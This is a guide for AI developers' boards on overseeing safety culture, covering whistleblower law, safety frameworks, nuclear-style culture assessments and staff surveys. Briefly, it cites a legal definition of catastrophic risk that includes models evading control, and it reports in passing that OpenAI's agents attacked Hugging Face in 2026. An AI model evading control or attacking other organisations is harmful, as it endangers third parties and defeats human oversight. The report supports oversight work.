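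The exception for accused people removes the duty to share a report with them, but it does not expressly forbid sharing it. An accused chief executive might still see the complaint if the staff who run the channel report to the chief executive. A board could close this gap by barring accused people from the file and sending such reports straight to the chair of the safety committee.

The quarterly rule gives the board a less accurate overview of employees' concerns than LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, argues. A tester who thinks three days was too short to test a model may be unable to point to a specific danger or a breach of the Act, yet that complaint is probably closer to the everyday culture a director wants to understand than a warning of catastrophe is. A quarter with no disclosures could mean that the company is safe, that employees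 are afraid to report, or that nobody knows the channel exists.

### The gaps that legal critics found

LawAI welcomes much of SB 53 but identifies several weaknesses:

- **Who can report.** It is unclear whether "covered employees" means a few safety specialists or everyone who works on information security. Contractors are outside the section, although developers often hire them for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Outside evaluation companies have no protection either.
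- **How bad the danger must be.** A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI points out that on this wording a danger of 49 deaths would not qualify.
- **What kind of danger counts.** The definition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever the scale.
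- **Mismatched tests.** Good faith is enough to use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An honest employee with thin evidence could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.
- **Small penalties.** The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a breach of the whistleblower rules, against up to $1 million for other breaches of the Act.

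The last weakness is less serious than it looks from the figure, because employees can also sue. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to how the company treated them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. All employees with contracts under California law, not only covered employees, are also protected when they report a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a manager.

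AIWI, which helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers, recommends in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that laws protect reports of danger to public safety, health or national security, however the danger arises. Even without such laws, a board could open the company's own reporting channel to contractors, drop the casualty threshold and protect anyone who reports in good faith.

Directors should also ask whether the company regards itself as a large developer. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known one, while three days later Kodama and Chen named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that California and EU rules govern. Companies seldom publish how much computing a model took to train, so outsiders can disagree about which companies qualify, but a company's managers know the answer.

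Whistleblower protection also depends on where staff are employed. SB 53 protects staff whose contracts fall under California law, and since August 2026 an EU directive has protected those whose contracts fall under EU law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London on a British contract would have to rely on British whistleblowing law instead. A group-wide policy could give all staff the same written rights, but not the same access to a court.

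New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and publish more detailed safety frameworks.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0 per cent meant the framework did not mention the subject and 100 per cent meant it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

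Three of the criteria concern culture: tone from the top, risk culture and speaking up. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower. NVIDIA had the highest score, 75 per cent, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each received 50 per cent, Anthropic for mandatory training in information security and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A director would learn little from either about whether a tester can object to a launch.

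Scores for speaking up varied more widely. Most companies outside the table below scored 10 per cent or less.

| Company | Speak-up score | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports of non-compliance to the executive who oversees the policy; a route to directors if the report concerns that executive; no non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
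| G42 | 90% | Anonymous reporting through defined channels, with prompt handling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, not practice, and they acknowledge that a company could do better or worse than its documents suggest. They cite xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing. They considered only the frameworks, so a strong speak-up policy in a separate document would earn little credit. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework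 of G42, an Emirati company that shares the top speak-up score.

Some of the scores are out of date. The study used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. It gave Anthropic 25 per cent for board oversight because the policy named no risk committee, but Anthropic has since disclosed one in its stock-market filing. Directors should check each promise in the table against the current policy before relying on it.

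*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at whether companies publish a whistleblowing policy. It found none for several companies, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, which also skipped that part of the institute's questionnaire. Another company had told the institute much more than it had published, including who oversees the whistleblowing function and how independent its investigations are. Public documents can therefore understate a company's arrangements. Directors can read the internal policy, so they have little reason to rely on an outside rating of the public one.

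Outside ratings are more useful for showing how promises change. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework of February 2025 with its August version and found that xAI had often changed "would" to "may" and had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SB 53 could encourage more changes like these, because a large developer now risks a fine for breaking its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to break. Any director can compare two versions of a policy and ask who wanted each change and whether the safety staff objected.

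### What a director can ask for now

A developer that has signed the EU Code and counts as a large developer under California law should already have most of the documents below. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes several of them in plain language.

- **The SB 53 disclosures and responses for every quarter so far**, with the monthly updates. Directors can compare what managers told the reporter with what they told the board.
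- **The list of covered employees.** The company has to notify these people of their rights, so it must know who they are. A short list means that few staff can use the statutory channel.
- **The latest anonymous staff survey**, including the questions and the response rate. If there isn't one, directors can ask how managers know that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- **The annual assessment of the safety framework.** Under the Code, this covers whether the company followed its own framework, with explanations for any failure to do so.
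- **The change log for the framework**, which should give a reason for each revision.
- **The full Model Report for the latest release.** The AI Office receives this document, and the public sees at most a summary. It has to explain why the company judged the risks acceptable and how it made the decision.
- **Incident reports** to the AI Office and to California's Office of Emergency Services, with any data on near misses.
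- **Requests for information from regulators**, and the company's replies.
- **The safety teams' requests for staff and computing time**, next to what they received.
- **The assurance report on risk management** that Measure 8.1 envisages, usually from internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of internal audit in seven of the 12 frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, so a director may discover that nobody has written one.

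## Commissioning an independent assessment, as nuclear plants do

A board that finds no assurance report on safety can commission one, adapting the procedure that American nuclear plants use. Every two years, a team surveys, interviews and observes a plant's staff. How independent the team's members are of the plant depends on the purpose of the assessment. An AI developer's board would have to change parts of the procedure but could keep most of it.

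### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure coolant.

The plant's staff had seen signs of the leak. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted for weeks, had been clogging every day or two. In 2000 workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but the plant restarted the reactor without cleaning them all off.

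The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, had previously regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and ratings had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The ratings did not directly cover safety culture. A board that sees only test results could be misled in the same way.

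As with Chernobyl, hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The case is good evidence that a plant can earn high ratings while a serious problem grows, but weaker evidence that a culture assessment would have found the problem.

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to raise its own standards. INPO's report on the Davis-Besse plant requires safety culture assessments every two years. The rule appears in *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

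### The ten traits

Assessors need a standard to judge a plant against. The US industry uses ten traits from INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012). A trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety ahead of competing priorities.

| Area | Trait | What assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Personal accountability | Everyone knows what they answer for on safety |
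| Individuals | Questioning attitude | Staff challenge assumptions and stop when they are unsure |
| Individuals | Safety communication | Information travels up the organisation as freely as down |
| Managers | Leadership accountability | Leaders' decisions, budgets and rewards put safety first |
| Managers | Decision-making | Staff choose the prudent option over the merely allowable one |
| Managers | Respectful work environment | People trust one another, and managers settle disagreements fairly |
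| Systems | Continuous learning | The organisation learns from its own mistakes and from other plants |
| Systems | Problem identification and resolution | Staff report problems early, and managers fix the causes |
| Systems | Environment for raising concerns | Staff can report a concern without fear of retaliation |
| Systems | Work processes | Managers plan and control work so that it stays safe |

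The regulator had published a similar list a year earlier. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) lists nine traits, because it does not treat decision-making as a separate trait. Eight came from a public workshop in February 2010, whose panel included plant operators, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, and members of the public. The NRC added the ninth, "questioning attitude", to guard against complacency, after an INPO study found strong support for it among plant staff. The NRC and the industry still used different terms for much the same things, which confused the plants, and they agreed on a common language in four more workshops that ended in January 2013.

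The list is based on agreement among people who know the industry, and on their experience of past accidents. It has no pass mark, and INPO describes safety culture as being on a continuum. It advises leaders to watch trends rather than absolute values.

The policy statement also lacks the force of law. The regulator called it an expectation and said it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the regulator for declaring "how swell it would be" if plants had good safety cultures but not requiring any plant to have one.

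### Five traits at an AI developer

INPO wrote its traits for people who run reactors, so a board would have to rewrite them before giving them to an assessor. The table below gives rewritten versions of the five traits most directly relevant to releasing a model.

| Trait | At a nuclear plant | At an AI developer | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning attitude | Staff stop when conditions are uncertain and assess the risk before going on | A model scores far lower than its predecessor on a dangerous skill, and the tester checks whether the test worked | The team reports the low score as good news |
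| Decision-making | Staff must show that an action is safe in order to proceed | The launch meeting asks the product lead for evidence that the model is safe enough, and one named person decides | The safety lead has to prove harm to get a delay |
| Leadership accountability | Leaders supply enough people and equipment, and reward safe behaviour | Managers give testers more computing time when testing runs late | Testers get whatever time is left before the launch |
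| Problem identification and resolution | Staff log even minor problems, and managers look for the causes | An engineer logs that a monitoring tool was off for an hour, and someone follows the fix to the end | The same fault turns up in three releases in a row |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can raise a concern through a process outside their managers' control | A researcher disputes a result in an open channel, and her next pay review is normal | Researchers voice their doubts only in private messages, or after they leave |

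The decision-making row is the hardest to apply. A reactor has design limits, and an operator can show that the pressure is within them. Nobody can yet show in the same way that a general-purpose model is safe, so a developer that took the rule literally might never release anything. An assessor would have to look at who has the burden of proof in launch meetings and how much evidence the others accept.

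### The IAEA's method: describe first, judge later

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) gives the most detailed public instructions for studying culture in a technical organisation. It was written for plants assessing themselves, but outsiders can follow the same steps. The guide advises first-time assessors to get outside help, because the work requires knowledge of psychology and sociology that engineers rarely have.

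Its central rule is to separate what a culture is from what it should be. Suppose an assessor reads the chat channel for a coming launch and notices that testers answer one another's questions but no manager ever writes there. That observation is a description, while "managers neglect safety" is a judgement that could be wrong, because the managers may be staying out so that testers can speak freely. An assessor who writes down the judgement first will probably stop looking for other explanations.

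The IAEA recommends five methods, each with its own weaknesses:

- **Documents** reveal how the organisation thinks and how it intends to behave. Staff may have written them mainly to satisfy outsiders.
- **A questionnaire** reaches everyone and lets the team compare departments. The numbers can look more precise than they are, and the IAEA considers that a response rate below 70 per cent weakens them further.
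- **Interviews** uncover the reasoning behind what people do, especially when the interviewer asks a few open questions and lets the other person lead. They are not anonymous, and staff may see the interviewer as management's agent.
- **Focus groups** let the team watch how colleagues treat one another, including who falls silent. One dominant member can distort the discussion.
- **Observation** captures behaviour as it happens. People act differently when someone is watching, and observers tend to generalise from a few cases.

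A team of eight to twelve people, including at least one specialist in safety culture, then works through the following steps:

1. Senior managers agree the scope with the team, set aside time and money, and decide in advance how they will respond to the results.
2. The team uses each method separately, so that the interviews do not simply chase whatever the questionnaire found.
3. For each method, members draft their own lists of themes and then agree on a common one.
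4. The team combines the themes from all the methods into one picture of the culture, keeps the contradictions, and goes back for more interviews if it needs them.
5. It finishes the description in writing.
6. Only then does it compare the description with the standard and pick out strengths and weaknesses.
7. It takes the findings to senior managers in a workshop, and managers then discuss them with the staff.
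8. Managers and staff write the action plan together, as a separate document from the report.
9. Six to eighteen months later, someone checks whether the actions have worked.

The IAEA illustrates the analysis with three focus groups at an imaginary plant. In one, new employees got on well with each other, but people from different levels were stiff together. In another, maintenance staff were friendly among themselves but at odds with the planners. In the third, the young participants hardly spoke. By combining these and other observations, the team reached conclusions that no single group would have fully supported: the plant had separate subcultures, departments coordinated badly, and staff paid little attention to integrating newcomers.

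The IAEA presents an assessment as a way for an organisation to learn about itself. This partly conflicts with a board's need to decide how far it can rely on the managers who will bring it the next release decision. The IAEA warns that staff turn defensive when they feel audited, that nobody should use the results to assign blame, and that the findings do not amount to an index or a ranking. Staff may say less if they think their words will be used against a manager they like.

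A board can reduce the conflict but not remove it. It could promise that nobody will face discipline because of what the assessors hear, except for serious misconduct, and tell executives that it will hold them to the action plan. The board would then judge executives by how they respond to the findings rather than by the findings themselves, which would give them less reason to influence what staff tell the assessors.

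### Monitoring panels between assessments

A plant's culture can change a good deal in two years, so US plants also monitor it continuously. In NEI's model, middle managers and the people who run the plant's data systems form a monitoring panel that meets three or four times a year. The site's most senior managers discuss the panel's report at least twice a year. A company with several plants may add an annual review by its top executives.

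Before each meeting, panel members sort recent events by trait. Most of the material comes from the corrective action programme, the plant's log of problems and what staff did about them. NEI suggests paying special attention to entries that are emotionally charged, or whose writers doubt that managers can deal with recurring problems. At an AI developer, one such entry might be a ticket in which an engineer says she is reporting the same broken monitor for the fourth time. The chair records dissenting opinions. Sensitive complaints may go straight to senior managers, and the panel may see only the trends in them.

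The first version of the guide, from late 2010, led some plants to spend their meetings reviewing data. According to *Public Meeting on NEI 09-07 Pilot*, one monitoring panel struggled to decide which events were serious enough to code, and a group of site leaders did not use the numerical worksheet because the data were hard to interpret. The 2014 revision calls for fewer sources and a more self-critical conversation. EFCOG's *Safety Culture Monitoring Process/Panel*, from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, recommends the same framework, so organisations other than power plants also consider it worth adopting.

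The weakness is that managers are reviewing a culture they shape. The nuclear industry relies on two outside checks. The regulator's resident inspectors work at the plant every day, and the company's own off-site review board is supposed to step in when site leaders stop being self-critical. No regulator keeps an inspector inside an AI developer, so the safety committee would have to do the work of both the inspectors and the review board. It should receive the panel's written report, including any dissent, rather than a summary from the chief executive.

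### When the regulator does the assessing

If a plant's performance has deteriorated badly, the NRC sends a large inspection team under Inspection Procedure 95003. In most cases the company has already paid for a third-party assessment of its safety culture, which the NRC defines as one done by people who work for neither the plant nor its operator. The inspectors evaluate that assessment and then carry out their own.

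The NRC issued its current instructions for this second assessment in April 2025. Several of its rules would cost an AI developer's board little to copy:

- At least two assessors, working independently, study each trait with at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid if different methods agree and reliable if different assessors do.
- The inspectors choose the members of focus groups at random. A manager asked for ten representative people would be tempted to send ten contented ones.
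- Anyone on the site who wants to talk to the team may do so.
- The team asks for the past five years' culture assessments, a year of minutes from senior management and budget meetings, a sample of performance reviews with the names removed, and the documents behind managers' pay and bonuses.
- Dislike of a manager's personal style does not count as evidence about the culture. Low morale counts only if it contributes significantly to a weakness in safety.

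The inspectors may also count how often supervisors mention deadlines in meetings compared with safety, or what proportion of annual reviews mention a person's decisions about safety. An assessor at an AI developer could count mentions of deadlines and safety in the messages in a launch channel, though the ratio would mean little until there was a second launch to compare it with.

The NRC treats findings as most serious when senior managers' attitudes or behaviour clearly conflict with any one of the traits, when a single critical department, such as operations or security, is weak on several traits, or when most departments are somewhat weak on several. These criteria give a board the kind of threshold that the IAEA avoids. A committee could decide in advance to review how the company approves releases if an assessment made either of the first two findings, counting the safety-testing team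 as a critical department.

When the regulator asks a company to commission an assessment, the regulator's inspectors check whether the scope and method match the request, and they interview staff themselves. Directors can do this on a small scale. After reading the report, two of them might each talk to ten people picked at random from the staff list, and ask the assessors to explain any large difference between the report and what they heard.

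Staff who reviewed the regulator's culture programme recommended that the regulator be able to do its own culture evaluations at plants with milder problems, if circumstances warrant. A board has even less reason to wait for serious trouble, since it can commission an assessment without anyone's permission.

### Do better scores go with safer plants?

All this effort assumes that plants with better safety cultures are safer. Morrow, Koves and Barnes, who worked for INPO and the regulator, tested this assumption in a 2014 paper in *Safety Science*. They compared measures of performance at 63 sites, nearly all those in the United States, with each site's scores on a questionnaire that about 2,900 people had answered. Sites with better scores tended to perform better over the same period, but the link with later performance was less clear.

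The correlations were mostly modest. If the correlation between scores and performance were 0.3, for example, scores would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance between sites. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.5. A board could not use a correlation of that size to predict which of two companies will have an accident.

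The direction of cause is also uncertain, because staff who know their plant has just had an emergency shutdown may answer more negatively. An average of 46 replies per site is a small sample of a workforce of several hundred. The performance measures mostly record minor events, since severe accidents are too rare to compare, and culture could plausibly affect small errors and large disasters differently.

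The study is still better evidence than Davis-Besse or Chernobyl, because it includes plants where nothing went wrong. But it tested a questionnaire, so it doesn't show how much interviews, focus groups and observation add. These are the most expensive parts of an independent assessment, and the case for them rests on Schein's argument that surveys miss what people take for granted, which is plausible but harder to test.

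### What does not carry over to AI developers

A nuclear plant runs the same reactor for decades, so assessors know which jobs matter and what normal work looks like. A frontier developer changes its product and its organisation several times a year. If it is assessed every two years, a team that caused concern in one assessment may no longer exist by the next.

The US nuclear industry also has decades of data from dozens of similar sites, whereas frontier developers have no shared survey. The IAEA would not regard this as a great loss, because it holds that each organisation's culture is unique and warns against using an assessment as a report card. A developer can instead compare itself with its own past, though fast growth complicates this. If the workforce has doubled since the last assessment, a better score may mean only that new staff have not yet become disillusioned. Assessors should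 therefore report separate results for staff who were there for both assessments.

Plants also keep a detailed log of small problems, which provides most of the material for their monitoring panels. An AI developer may carefully log software bugs but not, say, safety tests that a team cut short. If so, starting a log of such problems would probably do more good than setting up a panel without one.

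INPO considers safety, production and cost control at a plant "quite complementary", and an operator that wrecks its reactor loses all future earnings from it. An AI developer that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from a flawed model would fall on other people. Staff who follow the traits put safety above competing goals, and the pressure to meet those goals may be stronger at an AI developer.

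The legal difference between nuclear plants and AI developers is smaller than it looks. The US nuclear regulator cannot punish a plant simply for having a poor safety culture, and plants assess themselves partly because their own industry body insists on it. AI developers have no industry body with comparable influence, so for now the pressure would have to come from their boards.

### Writing the brief

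The committee that wants the assessment should choose the assessor, pay from its own budget and decide whether to hire the same people again. An assessor who depends on the chief executive for the next contract has a reason to please them. The assessor's firm should not sell the company other services or expect to be hired to fix the problems it finds. Former employees who still hold shares also have a conflict of interest, though interviewing a few of them may be useful because of what they know.

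Few people are qualified to assess both safety culture and AI. The NRC (2020) requires the leader of a culture team to have taken part in an earlier culture inspection as a qualified assessor, but no comparable pool of experienced assessors exists for AI developers. A reasonable team would pair someone who has assessed culture in nuclear power, aviation or medicine with someone who has tested large models. The culture assessor would notice an awkward silence, and the AI specialist would know whether the point that prompted it was important. When interviewing candidates for the team, a board committee could ask how they would report a finding about the chief executive.

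The board also has to pick the standard. The ten traits are the easiest to explain. The IAEA has since developed a harmonised model meant to suit facilities other than power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, but it too would need rewriting for AI.

The assessors could divide the company into ten functional areas and run two focus groups of eight in each, with a different assessor for each group. That would reach 160 people, about 3 per cent of a company of Anthropic's size. The areas should include product and sales as well as the safety teams, because a tester's freedom to delay a model depends on how other staff react. The sample should also include long-term contractors. Executives and the committee itself should take part too, because INPO applies the idea of safety culture to everyone from the board down.

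The assessment team needs the full staff list to draw its sample, and it needs access to launch meetings and the channels where people discuss launches. Managers will have valid concerns about trade secrets and security, but background checks and reading documents on site can address most of them. The assessors should list in their report anything they asked for and did not get.

**Confidentiality.** The NRC tells the staff it interviews that, as far as possible, it will not attribute what it learns to individuals. Under draft instructions for focus groups, inspectors will also destroy their records of who took part, nobody may punish a person for cooperating, and anyone can ask for a private interview. Assessors should explain any exceptions to confidentiality before the conversation starts. For example, under the IAEA's method, a team that sees a potentially unsafe condition tells the managers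 concerned at once. At an AI developer, assessors should also explain that talking to them may not count as a protected report under California's SB 53, and tell anyone who reveals a serious danger where to report it with legal protection.

Nobody inside the company, including directors, should see interview notes or individual survey replies. In a team of four, even an unsigned quotation can identify its author, so the brief should set a minimum size for any group whose results are reported separately. The full report should reach the committee and the chief executive on the same day, so that managers can correct factual errors in a written annex but cannot negotiate the wording beforehand. Lawyers may suggest commissioning the work through an outside law firm to keep the findings out of court. Before agreeing, the committee should ask whether staff could still see the findings, since the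 IAEA expects the whole workforce to hear and discuss them.

**Frequency.** INPO requires an assessment every two years, and the IAEA suggests a full one every two to three. A fast-growing developer should probably commission a full assessment every two years, and a smaller study after a large reorganisation, the departure of a safety leader or a serious incident. The IAEA lists staff feeling overassessed as a common pitfall, so a committee that adds a study should cancel something else, such as that quarter's staff survey.

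## Running an employee survey and reading its results

An independent assessment like the one described above would reach about 160 people every two years. A survey can reach the whole workforce every year for much less money. But it measures only safety climate, so directors learn what staff are willing to say and have to infer the rest of the safety culture.

Much of what outsiders hear about the safety climate at AI developers comes from people who have left or who talk to reporters. When Jan Leike, who had jointly led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, made a similar complaint after leaving. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety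 employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear executives will put profit before safety. Even if all those sources worked at Anthropic, they would make up only about half a per cent of its staff, whereas a board can survey the rest as well.

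### What to ask

The board wants to know whether staff can raise a concern safely, whether concerns change decisions, and whether the schedule takes priority when it conflicts with safety. The statements below are examples for an AI developer. Staff would answer each with "agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree", "disagree" or "don't know".

| What the board wants to know | Statement |
|---|---|
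| Can staff raise concerns safely? | I can tell my manager that a model is not ready without harming my career. |
| | I can challenge a launch decision by senior executives without harming my career. |
| Do concerns change decisions? | The last time I raised a safety concern, someone told me what happened to it. |
| | In the past year I have seen a safety concern change a plan. |
| Does the schedule win? | My team cuts safety work short when a launch date is close. |
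| | The company would delay a release rather than skip a test. |

Several of these statements are about events, because people can report what happened to them more reliably than they can judge a whole company. Agreeing with the statement about cutting safety work short suggests a problem, while agreeing with the others is a good sign. Analysts can therefore spot anyone who ticks "agree" throughout, because their answers contradict each other. The survey would also benefit from asking whether respondents held back a safety concern in the past year, and why.

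Most large companies already run an engagement survey, which asks whether staff are proud of the company, would recommend it to a friend and intend to stay. These surveys don't measure safety culture. A researcher may love her work and plan to stay for years, yet believe that nobody would delay a launch over a safety concern she raised. Concern about safety could even raise engagement, if people stay because they think the company would be worse without them.

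### Edmondson's psychological safety scale

The best-known questionnaire about speaking up comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). The paper defines psychological safety as team members' shared belief that their team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Such risks include admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. Edmondson's earlier study of a hospital found that nurses in one team thought it natural to report a drug error, while nurses in another described being treated as if they were on trial for one.

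Psych Safety's summary of *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes how Amy Edmondson built her seven-statement scale. She attended eight team meetings and held 17 interviews at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 staff, and based several of the statements on what people told her. Then 427 members of 51 teams responded to the statements. The scale's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related statements, was 0.82 out of a possible 1, a good score for such a short scale.

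Respondents rate each statement about their team from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Positive statements include that it is safe to take a risk on the team and that members can bring up tough issues. Negative statements, such as that the team often holds mistakes against people, are scored in reverse. In NovoPsych's *TPS 7 questionnaire* (2025), for example, someone who answers "very inaccurate" to the statement that team-mates are hard to ask for help scores 7.

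The scale covers only team-mates, so it leaves out the executive who sets the launch date. A close-knit evaluation team could average 6.5 out of 7 and still agree that nobody above them listens. The scale is most useful for finding teams whose members hide problems from one another. A board that wants to compare its results with published ones should check which version it has. *Psychological Safety*, an unsigned copy in circulation, uses a five-point scale on which an average of 4 is high. Psych Safety, which also publishes its own free survey questions, recommends Edmondson's original wording to anyone who needs comparable results. It adds that five statements about speaking up reveal more than twenty that cover everything shallowly. Edmondson's seven statements and the eight questions suggested above would take staff a few minutes.

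### What the Baker Panel found at BP

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A federal accident investigator urged BP's board to commission an independent study of the company's safety culture. The result was the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker.

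BP executives had been tracking injury rates, which were better than the industry average and still improving. They took this as a sign that the refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which the industry calls process safety. But falls and vehicle accidents have different causes from explosions, and the panel concluded that the injury figures had given executives "a false sense of confidence". A board that relies on engagement scores to judge safety would make a similar mistake.

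The panel found no existing questionnaire about process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries answered it, a response rate of 72 per cent. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers from employees whose jobs involved process hazards.

| Statement, worded so that agreement is favourable | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
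|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 67 | 72 | 86 | 87 | 95 |
| Workers bother to report minor incidents and near misses | 56 | 47 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54 | 56 | 80 | 69 | 83 |

Although the refineries had the same owner, the best and worst differed by about 30 points on every row. The answers also depended heavily on the question. At Carson, 86 per cent believed the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, but only 54 per cent thought their colleagues reported small incidents. A survey that asked only about encouragement would have made Carson look better than it was.

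Differences between job levels were just as large. At Texas City, 46 per cent of contractors and 33 per cent of operators agreed that safety came second to production in their work group, against 7 per cent of operations managers. At Toledo, 52 per cent of operators did not think they could challenge refinery management without fear, compared with 24 per cent of operations managers. Even at Cherry Point, which had the best results, only 49 per cent of maintenance technicians rejected the idea that production came first, compared with 94 per cent of their managers. Managers are the people a board hears from most, and they may sincerely assure it that the culture is healthy when many of their workers disagree.

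Across the five refineries, 11 per cent of contractors thought they could not safely challenge their supervisor, while 38 per cent thought the same of refinery management. The table of statements for AI developers therefore covers managers and executives separately.

The panel treated the answers as perceptions rather than facts and checked them against interviews, site visits and documents. At Cherry Point, its interviewers noticed overconfidence, and sometimes hostility to head office's safety programmes, that could make staff less alert to the refinery's risks. Believing their site is the safest may lead staff both to give it excellent scores and to stop looking for problems.

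Directors can't assume that anyone will fix the problems a survey finds. Texas City had commissioned its own study of its culture, and in January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported that staff had a strong sense that a lack of resources contradicted the site's commitment to safety. The refinery responded to this and other assessments with plans and initiatives, which the panel judged largely ineffective.

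The Baker panel published its questionnaire, but few organisations seem to have used it, according to a poll two years later of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list (*The impact of the BP baker report*).

### Do better answers go with fewer accidents?

Researchers have tested this mostly on workplace injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) pooled earlier studies of what makes people work safely and what prevents accidents. Of the factors it compared, safety climate shared by a whole group had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites that analysis and others when it calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. "Robust" here means that studies find the link repeatedly, which doesn't mean the link is strong.

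Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, measured how strongly safety climate is linked to injuries. When researchers surveyed a group first and counted its injuries afterwards, the average correlation was −0.24 over 11 results, where the minus sign means that better climate went with fewer injuries. The link is modest, as in the study of US nuclear plants, and climate accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. The link also varied a great deal between workplaces, with a likely range of −0.65 to +0.18, so in some places better scores may not go with fewer injuries.

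Beus and colleagues then analysed studies that had counted injuries before surveying staff. The correlation was −0.29, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap widely. Accidents therefore seem to change climate about as much as climate predicts accidents, a possibility that the nuclear study could not rule out. A survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026, just after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, would have measured staff's shock at the attack as well as the habits that led to it. A good score after a quiet year may partly reflect luck. The Baker Panel surveyed Texas City 14 months after its explosion, which may have lowered the results there, but the explosion is less likely to explain the equally poor results at Toledo, Ohio.

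Some other findings from the same analysis affect how a board should design its survey:

- Climate scores predicted injuries less well the longer researchers went on counting them. At a company that reorganises several times a year, a score may be out of date within months.
- Staff's view of management's commitment to safety had the most dependable link with later injuries, at −0.30. Questions about executives should stay in even if executives find them uncomfortable.
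- Questions about how dangerous the job is made the link look stronger than it was, because some jobs are dangerous however well managers behave. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a question about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It would measure opinions about AI, and a company full of worried researchers would score badly whatever its managers did.

Injury records can also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a federal audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries in the United States go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A workplace where people are afraid to report injuries could have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries, which would make climate look less useful for predicting injuries than it is.

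The bigger limitation is that these studies mostly relied on the kind of injury count that misled BP's executives. Nobody can yet say whether a good score at an AI developer goes with fewer unsafe releases. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concludes that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is "not as clear cut as commonly assumed", but still recommends climate surveys as a diagnostic tool. Directors can reasonably use a survey in the same way, to find out which teams to look at more closely, but they should not treat a rising score as evidence that the next model will be safe.

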